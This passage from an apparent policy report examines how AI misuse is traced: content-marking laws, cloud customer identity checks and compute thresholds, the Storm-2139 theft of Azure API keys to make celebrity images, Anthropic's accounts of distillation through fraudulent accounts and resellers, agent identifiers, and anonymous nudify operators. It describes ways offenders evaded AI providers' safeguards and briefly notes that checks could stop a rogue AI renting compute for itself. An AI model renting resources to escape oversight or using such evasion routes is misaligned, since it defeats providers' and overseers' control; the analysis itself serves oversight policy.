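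The EU and California also seem to be encouraging similar systems. The chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules said that California's Act helped them define those rules, in a statement reproduced in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). A company that sells in both places has reason to build one system for both. If that system includes California's fields, European investigators will get the provider's name and a unique identifier, neither of which Article 50 requires.

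In Indicator's March 2026 audit, the AI tools had marked their output but platforms often missed the marks, which suggests that the remaining problem lies with platforms. Article 50 puts its duties on the companies that make and use the tools. The Commission doesn't treat platforms that only host other people's content as deployers, and only encourages them to preserve marks. California and China place duties on platforms directly. If someone repeats Indicator's audit after January 2027, the results for large platforms in California should show fairly well whether a legal duty helps.

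### Providers with no local presence

Article 50 formally applies to foreign providers if they offer their system in the EU or if people in the EU use its output. The Guidelines exempt providers outside the EU who don't offer their systems there and whose output reaches the EU only through incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. Even then, an authority may treat the output itself as non-compliant.

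A foreign company with no office, staff or bank account in the EU can ignore a fine, and a small company's fine may be only 3% of a modest turnover. The authority's best option is then often to pursue a professional user in the EU who publishes unlabeled deepfakes made with the company's system. That doesn't help when the user is also abroad or is a private person.

California uses the sites that host generative AI systems as gatekeepers. From 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2025), these sites must not knowingly offer a system that omits the hidden disclosures. The Act defines them as sites that let Californians download a system's source code or model weights (its trained parameters). The developer may be anonymous or on another continent, but a site such as Hugging Face has a business to protect. The FCC uses the same method when it makes US phone companies refuse calls from a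 foreign phone company.

The rule has large gaps. It covers only sites that act "knowingly", so a site that doesn't check its models is protected. Someone can also download the model from a site abroad, or may already have it. It is unclear how the rule applies to open-weight models, whose users decide whether to run the marking software. If a court held that such a model doesn't place disclosures, hosts might have to withdraw many harmless models.

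The Act's licensing rules don't close these gaps. A provider who learns that an identifiable licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee fails to do so, the provider must tell the Attorney General. These rules could work well against a company that builds an app on a licensed model, but they do nothing about an anonymous person who downloaded the model, and providers have no duty to monitor licensees. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill still made model developers police their customers.

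China can enforce its labelling rules through more intermediaries. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials before they list it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI labeling measures and mandatory national standards take effect September 1* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* shows that the mandatory technical standard also covers companies that offer AI to the public through programming interfaces. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving the app to another company. The government can also block foreign websites.

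None of the three laws can mark the output of an open-weight voice model that someone already has and runs at home. A Chinese platform might still label the audio as suspected AI content, but investigators would have to start from the account that posted it, as they would without any marking law.

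## Identity checks for customers of cloud computing

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no account record with an AI company. But anyone who needs more computing power than they own must rent it from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would make these companies establish who their customers are before serving them, as banks must. The US Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but apparently never finalized it. In November 2026 it adopted a narrower rule meant to stop Chinese companies, and those from other arms-embargoed countries, from renting large numbers of advanced chips.

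### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out the plan for identity checks on cloud customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers rent US servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. Some rent through foreign resellers of US cloud services, which may not record who their customers are and may be beyond the reach of US legal demands.

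The proposal covered any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It applied to free trials, virtual servers, whole machines and proxy services, but not to domain name registration. US resellers had the same duties, while foreign subsidiaries of US companies had none.

Each company would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme:

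1. Collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers, and the internet (IP) addresses they use to reach the account.
2. If the customer is an organisation, identify its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who have substantial control over it or own at least 25%.
3. Verify the identity of any customer or beneficial owner who is foreign. The company could choose its own methods, provided they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the person was.
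4. Decide when to refuse, monitor or close an account if verification fails.
5. Keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

Because the proposal required companies to verify only foreigners, a foreign hacker could pose as an American. The hacker would have to supply the same details, but nobody would have to check them. The bureau asked the public whether those details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. The proposal also did little about domestic offenders. Kramer, who ordered the fake Biden calls, could have rented a server without verification.

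A US company could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar programme. If evidence showed that the reseller was not following it, the US company would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could let them train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the definition of such models could cover every sufficiently large model, because it left the Commerce Secretary to set the technical limits later.

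Finally, the Secretary could ban or restrict accounts through "special measures" against a foreign person with a pattern of misusing US cloud services, or against everyone in a country that was the source of a lot of misuse. Before acting against a country, the Secretary had to consider whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how much help US investigators had received from it. Like the FCC's power to disconnect phone companies, this would have let the government act without identifying each offender. However, a measure against a whole country would also have restricted honest customers there.

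### What became of the proposal

The proposal implemented two executive orders. The first, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day of that term, called for the identity checks and special measures. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind those additions. He does not appear to have withdrawn his own order, so Commerce could probably still require identity checks.

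The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that a final rule followed. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, also suggests that none did. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. It would add much less if companies already had to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs.

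The future of the Commerce office in charge of the proposal is also uncertain. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, Jeydel argues that the FCC's recent national security rules raise serious questions about the office's purpose.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a narrower plan. Thorough checks would apply only to customers who rent enough computing power, or compute, to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

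Egan and Heim give several reasons for checking customers when they rent compute. More training compute usually produces a more capable model, so the amount is a rough guide to the risk. Few companies can supply large amounts of compute, and most of them are American. These companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they can estimate a customer's total use without seeing the customer's data. They can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that the checks could stop a rogue AI system from renting computers for itself, because the customer would have to be a real legal entity.

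They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, or Anthropic's Claude 2. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. The cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

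The checks could be much stricter than those in the Commerce proposal. A customer might have to provide proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, the purpose of the project, and a government identity number for every beneficial owner. The cloud company would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

A threshold also needs regular adjustment. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But frontier models keep growing, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, a frontier training run in late 2026 would use 8 to 64 times as much compute as one in 2023.

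### The compute needed for a million fakes

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that generating a fake image takes ten seconds on one H100 and generating a short voice clip takes three, both of which are probably overestimates.

| Task | Time on one H100 | Operations | Share of a GPT-4-sized threshold |
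| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a model like GPT-4 | Over 600 years | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Make a million fake images | 116 days | 10²² | 0.05% |
| Make a million voice clips | 35 days | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.015% |

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the million images cost about $8,300. The offender would have to make two billion images to reach the threshold, while the fake Biden campaign needed only one recording. Even if each image took 100 times as much computing, a million would still use only 5% of the threshold.

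A threshold can therefore catch an organisation that trains its own frontier model, perhaps to automate cyberattacks, but not people who use existing models for fraud or deepfakes. Egan and Heim deliberately exclude the running of finished models from their scheme, and argue that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. They acknowledge that some dangerous models are small, including ones that raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

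The identity checks in the Commerce proposal had no threshold, so they would have covered a foreign customer who rented one chip to make fake images. But the customer's name would help only if investigators knew which cloud company to ask. They can often find this out after a cyberattack, because the traffic comes from the IP address of a rented server, but a fake image normally contains nothing that identifies the server that made it. General identity checks are therefore more useful against hackers, the main target of the proposal, than against people who make deepfakes.

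Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold. That seems sensible, though the light checks probably won't help solve many deepfake cases.

### The 2026 rule on renting chips

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. They could do so because the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

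A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a US rule on who can use advanced chips remotely. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of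 January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast the chips can work. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Commerce adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading work across them.

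This limit applies to the speed of the chips, while Egan and Heim's threshold applies to the total amount of computing. At full speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months to do as much computing as GPT-4's training took, so the rule can cover customers who would never reach that total. But the limit is still far higher than small-scale misuse requires, since eight H100s could make the million fake images in about two weeks.

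The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in the countries of concern (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters can't protect themselves by not asking, because export law counts deliberately avoiding the facts as "knowledge".

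Commerce added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Johnson mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have ended up in China.

The rule is of limited use for attribution because it requires exporters and data centres to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is based, but not what the customer does with the chips. A criminal group from a country without an arms embargo could rent a thousand H100s without triggering the data-centre limit.

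### How identity checks have worked in finance

Egan and Heim draw on the experience of banks, which have worked with know-your-customer (KYC) rules the longest. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people split larger sums across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim think this would be difficult, because training works best on thousands of closely connected chips and an order of that size usually involves negotiating with a sales team. They also want cloud companies to compare customer information, although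 US competition law may restrict this.

Customers can also evade the checks by using a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and can hide its real owner. Under international standards, firms that set up companies should establish who their customers are. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy shell companies are to obtain. Their team sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in over 180 countries, posing as various kinds of customer, including some who looked like corrupt officials or financiers of terrorism.

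Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, but offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask for documents.

The experiment measured replies to emails, and some of the firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. Still, an offender needs only one careless firm. If each reply has a 48% chance of coming from a firm that doesn't check properly, the chance that at least one of five replies does is

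1 − 0.52⁵ ≈ 96%

The same reasoning applies to small cloud rentals, which many companies and resellers offer. It applies less to frontier training, because four large companies dominate the US cloud market and few other companies worldwide could supply enough chips.

The results are a particular problem for the Commerce proposal, because a foreign hacker could set up a US company and rent servers in its name. The cloud provider would have to verify the hacker's identity only if that company disclosed a foreign owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of companies' real owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less of a problem. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

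### Cost, privacy and customers moving abroad

Before writing its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for advice and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported keeping better records, but most expected substantial costs, and some thought the checks would fail because hackers know how to avoid them.

The bureau estimated the cost at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because nobody knew how many resellers the rule would affect. The low figure assumes about 25 companies, while the high figure counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. Checking one customer and recording the result would take an average of 20 minutes.

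US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with all the rules against financial crime. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a handful of customers, and that cloud companies may already run similar checks on large buyers to make sure they can pay. This is a good answer for a scheme with a high threshold, but not for one that covers every account. To reduce costs, the bureau also offered to let companies adapt the checks to their own risks, let US resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and let companies with strong measures against abuse apply for an exemption.

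Some commenters worried that the checks would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. Egan and Heim answer that a cloud company can measure compute without reading a customer's code or data. That doesn't protect the customer's identity. The Commerce proposal would have required companies to hold personal details about every customer, including Americans, and a leak could expose people who had done nothing wrong. The bureau would have limited access to the records to staff who needed them, and it decided against requiring companies to collect and check national identity numbers.

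Several commenters on the special measures objected that customers would move to foreign cloud companies. Egan and Heim concede that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and they recommend agreeing common standards with Europe, Japan and other partners, much as governments have done for banks. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold its chips.

The November 2026 rule already uses control over chips in this way. It applies to advanced US chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese company can't escape it just by switching from an American cloud company to a Malaysian one. This works because frontier training requires large numbers of chips that few companies make. A fraudster who needs one chip for a few days can easily move to another provider, and no government is likely to control exports tightly enough to prevent this. The risk that customers will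 leave is therefore most serious for checks that would cover ordinary fraudsters.

### What a cloud company can't know

When a cloud company sells through a reseller, its records show only the reseller. Under the Commerce proposal, the US company would have to make sure that the reseller had an identification programme, but the reseller would hold the customers' names. An investigator would have to follow the chain from one company to the next, and might reach a reseller in a country that doesn't cooperate. The US company could then end the relationship, but that would not reveal who the customer was.

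A cloud company's records on a shell company may be complete and still fail to identify its real owner. The cloud company might have a valid certificate of incorporation, a working payment card and the name of a director who has never met the owner. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make spot checks, which is feasible for a few dozen frontier developers but not for millions of small accounts.

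Even when a cloud company has verified a customer's identity, it may not know what the customer did. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the company to see a customer's data. The company can still see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. This information may suggest whether the customer is training a model or running one, but not whether the customer is using the model to commit fraud.

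Cloud companies have no records of work done on chips they don't own. Egan and Heim consider extending their scheme to sellers of hardware and to companies that train models in their own data centres, though they think this would probably need a new executive order. The extended scheme would still leave out home computers. A gaming computer one-tenth as fast as an H100 could make a thousand fake images in little more than a day, and a register of everyone who owns one would be enormous and nearly useless.

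Most people who misuse AI don't need to rent a server or buy a chip, because they can use somebody else's app or chatbot. The cloud company's customer is then the business that runs the service, and only that business can connect a harmful request to a user's account.

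## Tracing stolen and disguised accounts at AI companies

An AI company can usually tell which account sent a harmful request, but the account may be stolen. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was making sexualised images of celebrities with its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The accounts belonged to ordinary customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A group with members in several countries, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had stolen the customers' credentials, built software for using them and resold the access.

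### Stolen keys

A program that uses Azure's AI models usually identifies the customer it belongs to by sending an API key, a string of 52 random characters, with every request. Nobody could realistically guess a key, but Azure accepts it from anyone who has it. Companies sometimes publish their keys by accident in code they share online.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group passed its users' requests through its own server, with stolen keys attached. Azure's logs therefore pointed to the customers whose keys had been stolen, not to the people who wrote the prompts. A robocall trace fails in the same way when it ends at a business with a hacked phone system.

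Microsoft revoked the first stolen key, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board, the company said in May 2025. Revoking one key does little to stop a thief if plenty of other keys are available.

Azure attaches signed records called Content Credentials to the images it generates, and Microsoft says these helped establish where many of the group's images came from. The group's software could strip the records, but evidently some images still had them. This is one of the few public cases in which Content Credentials helped an investigation. However, they only connected the images to Azure, so Microsoft still had to find the people who made them.

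### How the lawsuit produced names

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the filing date as 19 December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Masada explained in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company gather evidence about who ran the operation and how they made money.

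Most of the operators seemed to live abroad, so Microsoft had to explain why a Virginia court had jurisdiction over them. It argued that they had relied on US companies. The registries that manage .org and .net addresses are in Virginia, and the group's system saved its images to an Amazon computer there. This reliance also helps with enforcement, because a US court can give orders to a US registry even if the website's owner ignores the court.

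After the court unsealed the case on 10 January 2025, the members began to turn on one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) shows message-board users working out one member's real first name and linking to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers and blamed other members, and some members posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs.

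By 27 February Microsoft had names for four alleged members, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason, it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois. An alleged operator in Austria remained unnamed, as did seven alleged users. Microsoft knew four of those users only by aliases and the other three only by the countries where they seemed to live.

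The complaint gives no overall level of confidence, though it does say that defendants only "appear" to live in a given place. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind Microsoft's allegations. Microsoft had a good reason to keep the images and prompts out of its filings, which was to stop them from circulating further, but it also hasn't explained how it confirmed the tips, some of which came from people with a motive to shift the blame. A trial would test the evidence, but if the defendants never appear, the court could enter a default judgment without testing it, as happened in the voters' case against Kramer.

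The public record shows no arrest or judgment in the Storm-2139 case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against online crime, mentions arrests in Nigeria after one case and prison sentences in Egypt after another, but for this one it reports only the seizure of the group's domains. Punishment may still follow, because Microsoft referred people to the police in several countries, and the Egyptian sentences came 15 months after the company acted against that group.

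Microsoft says the members' reaction shows that its lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. The lawsuit certainly frightened them, but Microsoft has published no figures on whether the abuse fell or the users moved to another service. The method also relied on a group whose members knew things about one another, whereas a lone thief would have had no accomplice to send in a tip.

### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

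Other offenders open their own accounts under false pretences. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

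The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude, an average of about 670 per account, so any one account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding thousands of very similar prompts, all aimed at the same few abilities.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
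| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", partly by comparing internet addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This is better evidence than a name on an account, because an offender would have to disguise many things at once to avoid being identified. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

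Anthropic's post describes the evidence but contains no account records, internet addresses or metadata that an outsider could examine, even though Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. None of this makes the accusation false, but readers have to take most of it on trust.

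Even complete records might leave some doubt about who was responsible. Metadata connecting an account to a researcher shows that the researcher probably used it, but not that their employer told them to. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are hard to explain as the private project of a few employees. DeepSeek's smaller figure makes that explanation more plausible, though the shared payments and synchronised traffic count against it.

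In September 2026 Anthropic made broader accusations against seven Chinese companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total for all three companies accused in February. The increase may partly reflect better detection, but there is little sign that public exposure stopped the practice. The campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys as well as fraudulent accounts.

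Some of the prompts came from people who may not have known they were using Claude. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Chinese companies had diverted their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the replies as their own. Anthropic said this exposed sensitive military and government data. If one of those customers had asked for help with a crime, Anthropic would have found a fraudulent account in its logs, and only the Chinese company could have identified the customer.

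### The trade in access

Many offenders don't have to create accounts because they can buy access from resellers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building with about 30 tenants. One occupant said six of the tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude.

Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Robocallers do much the same when they return under a new company name, but an email address and a payment card are easier to replace than a phone company.

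A large reseller is also a better target than the accounts it sells. Microsoft's case list describes Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. Microsoft acted against the group by combining AI detection with a seizure of infrastructure, which by its own figures cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. These were general Microsoft accounts, not specifically AI accounts, but the result suggests that a few suppliers can be responsible for much of the trade.

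In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers who illegally sell China access to leading American models. Pursuing them would be easier where they rely on US banks, cloud companies or domain registries, as Storm-2139 relied on companies in Virginia. US authorities have much less to seize when Chinese customers pay a reseller through Chinese services.

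### What the logs hold, and for how long

Microsoft's complaint describes in unusual detail the records the company kept as of early 2025. By default, Azure stored all prompts to its OpenAI models and all their outputs for up to 30 days. It kept each customer's data separate and in the region where the customer used the service. Employees could read only material that an automated system had flagged as possible abuse, and only after a manager approved the request. For customers in the European Economic Area, those employees also had to be located there.

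Azure customers that handle confidential material, such as legally protected data, could apply to turn abuse monitoring off. If Microsoft approved, Azure stored none of their prompts or output. If someone then stole such a customer's key, an investigator would have no stored prompts to read.

Thirty days is short for an investigation. Microsoft found the misuse in late July 2024 and sued almost five months later. Azure would have deleted July's prompts by the end of August unless Microsoft had set them aside, which it could do because it was both a victim and the holder of the records. A celebrity who found one of the images online in October would have been too late, and could not have searched the logs herself. Outside investigators normally need a subpoena, a warrant or the company's voluntary help to see the logs. The marker method that Chocron and colleagues propose for AI agents relies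 on searching a provider's logs, so it would face the same deadline.

AI companies may keep account and payment records longer than prompts. These records can show who paid for an account, but without the prompts it may be impossible to prove which account produced a particular picture.

### No traceback duty for AI requests

Suppose a fraudster writes scam messages with a chatbot app. The app's maker buys access to the model from a reseller, which buys it from the company that runs the model. An investigator who starts with the model company would have to go through three sets of records:

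1. The model company finds the request and the reseller's account.
2. The reseller works out which of its customers sent the request.
3. The app maker finds the user.

As with a phone call, each company in the chain knows only those directly before and after it. The companies probably have at least some of the records needed for tracing, because each charges the next for use. But AI companies, resellers and app makers appear to have no shared duty like the phone industry's traceback rule, so an investigator may need a separate legal demand at every step.

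Contracts cover part of the gap. The Microsoft terms quoted in the complaint forbid customers to resell the service, make them responsible for what their users do, and require them to have measures to detect fraudulent users. But those terms don't require an app maker to know its users' names or to answer questions about a particular request. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities, which can help another company recognise the same offender, but the recipients don't have to reply with a customer's name.

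A large model company could add a traceback duty to its contracts. Honest app makers could comply fairly easily, but some might prefer a competitor that asked for less. This is an argument for a common rule. Resellers that break the rules would not answer traceback requests. The model company could then treat the reseller as the source, as the phone industry's traceback group would, and close its account, but that would accomplish little if the reseller had 20,000 others.

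### Identity checks for stronger capabilities

AI companies can make accounts harder to replace by checking identities before they grant access. Checking everyone is expensive, so they focus these checks on services that are more dangerous or easier to abuse. Microsoft requires all Azure users to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and sets further eligibility criteria for its OpenAI service. Only customers it has specifically approved can fully control the content filters. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the routes offenders had exploited most often.

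Determined offenders can get through such checks. internetcases' *Computer Crime* summarises a US court opinion from May 2026 about criminals who used shell companies and forged government identity documents to obtain Microsoft certificates that made their software look trustworthy. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the group carried on. The service in that case did not sell access to AI, but forged identity documents would be just as useful to someone applying for a less restricted model.

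Stolen keys are a separate problem, because the thief uses the account of a customer the company has already checked. Stricter checks at sign-up could even make theft more attractive, since a verified customer's key would give access to more services. The remedy is to make stolen keys less useful. Microsoft advises customers to replace long-lived keys with its managed sign-in system, or at least to change the keys regularly, but keys were still the default for most Azure services when Microsoft filed its complaint.

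### Identifiers for AI agents

When an agent books a hotel or contacts a stranger, the people it deals with can't see the account behind it. Chan and colleagues, who argue broadly for linking agents to people or companies, also propose agent IDs. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, so people could tell two customers' agents apart even if both used the same model. The identifier could link to further information, such as whether anyone had certified the agent's behaviour and who was responsible for it.

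The company that runs the agent is the obvious issuer of its identifier, because it already knows which account started the agent. An independent body could issue identifiers too, which would help people who run their own agents. Either issuer would need to sign the identifier, or anyone could copy one. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do, which is a more immediate problem for a company whose own agents can access its payroll or customer files.

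A website has practical reasons to refuse agents without an identifier. If an agent with an identifier keeps booking hotel rooms and abandoning the reservations, the hotel could block that agent instead of every agent from the same AI company. It could also complain to the identifier's issuer, which could close the account without telling the hotel whose it was. Websites could therefore create demand for identifiers even if no law required them.

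But identifiers would have the same weakness that Storm-2139 exploited. An agent running on a stolen account would carry the victim's identifier unless the issuer noticed the theft. Someone running an open-weight model could leave the identifier out and have the agent pose as a human visitor. The website would then have to tell agents from people, which is becoming difficult, or require human visitors to prove that they are human, so a rule for agents could lead to identity checks for everyone.

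### Surveillance of lawful users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and nearly all of them break no rules. A company that stores every prompt to catch a few offenders creates a collection that employees could misuse, hackers could steal and governments could demand. Identity checks make the collection more dangerous by attaching names to the prompts.

Anthropic's own investigation is good evidence for this objection. The company connected disguised accounts to particular researchers and senior staff by comparing request metadata with public profiles. The same technique could identify a dissident who used a reseller to ask Claude about a banned subject.

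Companies reply that they limit who can read the records and how long they keep them, as Azure does. These limits are valuable, but the company sets them and can change them, and outsiders can't easily check whether it follows them. Azure offers the option to store nothing to approved business customers, while a person using an app built on Azure has to accept whatever the app maker chose.

A better reply is that weak enforcement doesn't protect privacy either. According to ClawBeat, some of the Chinese companies bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. People who buy disguised access may avoid the AI company's identity check, but the reseller may sell their conversations.

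Companies could also make accounts traceable without keeping every prompt for years. Investigators already ask email providers to preserve particular records while they apply to a court for access. AI companies could likewise preserve a suspicious account's records and let everyone else's prompts expire after 30 days. That would help with offences discovered quickly, such as the celebrity images, but much less with those that take months to notice. Companies could similarly require thorough identity checks only for dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking tools. But they usually don't consider an image model that can make a convincing fake nude of a classmate dangerous enough for a passport check, so this compromise would leave many victims unable to identify the person responsible.

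## ClothOff and other anonymous operators of undressing apps

ClothOff is a website that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. A New Jersey girl alleges that a classmate used it in 2023 on an Instagram photo of her at the beach. According to New Jersey 101.5, her classmates made fake nudes of other girls too and shared them on Snapchat. Her lawyers cite a case in Spain in September 2023, in which ClothOff users made fake nudes of 21 girls aged 11 to 17.

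Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, tried a number of these undressing or "nudify" services. None checked whether the person in the photo had consented, most of those it tested would undress a child, and most gave no information about who ran them. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites a UNICEF survey that estimated that 1.2 million children had been targeted across 11 countries.

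If an operator runs an open-weight model, nobody else may have a record of who made which image.

### Who runs ClothOff

ClothOff's operators distorted their voices when they answered journalists' questions and once presented an AI-generated person as their chief executive. After a six-month investigation, The Guardian's *Revealed* (2024) named several people who had worked for ClothOff or appeared to be linked to it. The investigation led to Belarus and Russia through businesses registered in Europe and front companies in London.

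The operators also hid where their money came from. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that ClothOff collected payments through accounts on G2A, a video game marketplace, where the sales looked like purchases of gaming content. In CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, a Bellingcat researcher described other websites that ClothOff used to mislead payment companies.

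*Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* (Belanger, 2025) describes Der Spiegel's reporting on ClothOff, which drew on a whistleblower with access to internal company information. Der Spiegel found that ClothOff was planning a global expansion and owned ten other undressing services. Closing one website would therefore leave its operators with several others.

Journalists had names of possible ClothOff operators by February 2024, so attribution was possible. But a court needs proof and a way to reach the defendant, which is more than a newspaper needs to publish a link that "suggests" someone is involved.

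### The New Jersey lawsuits

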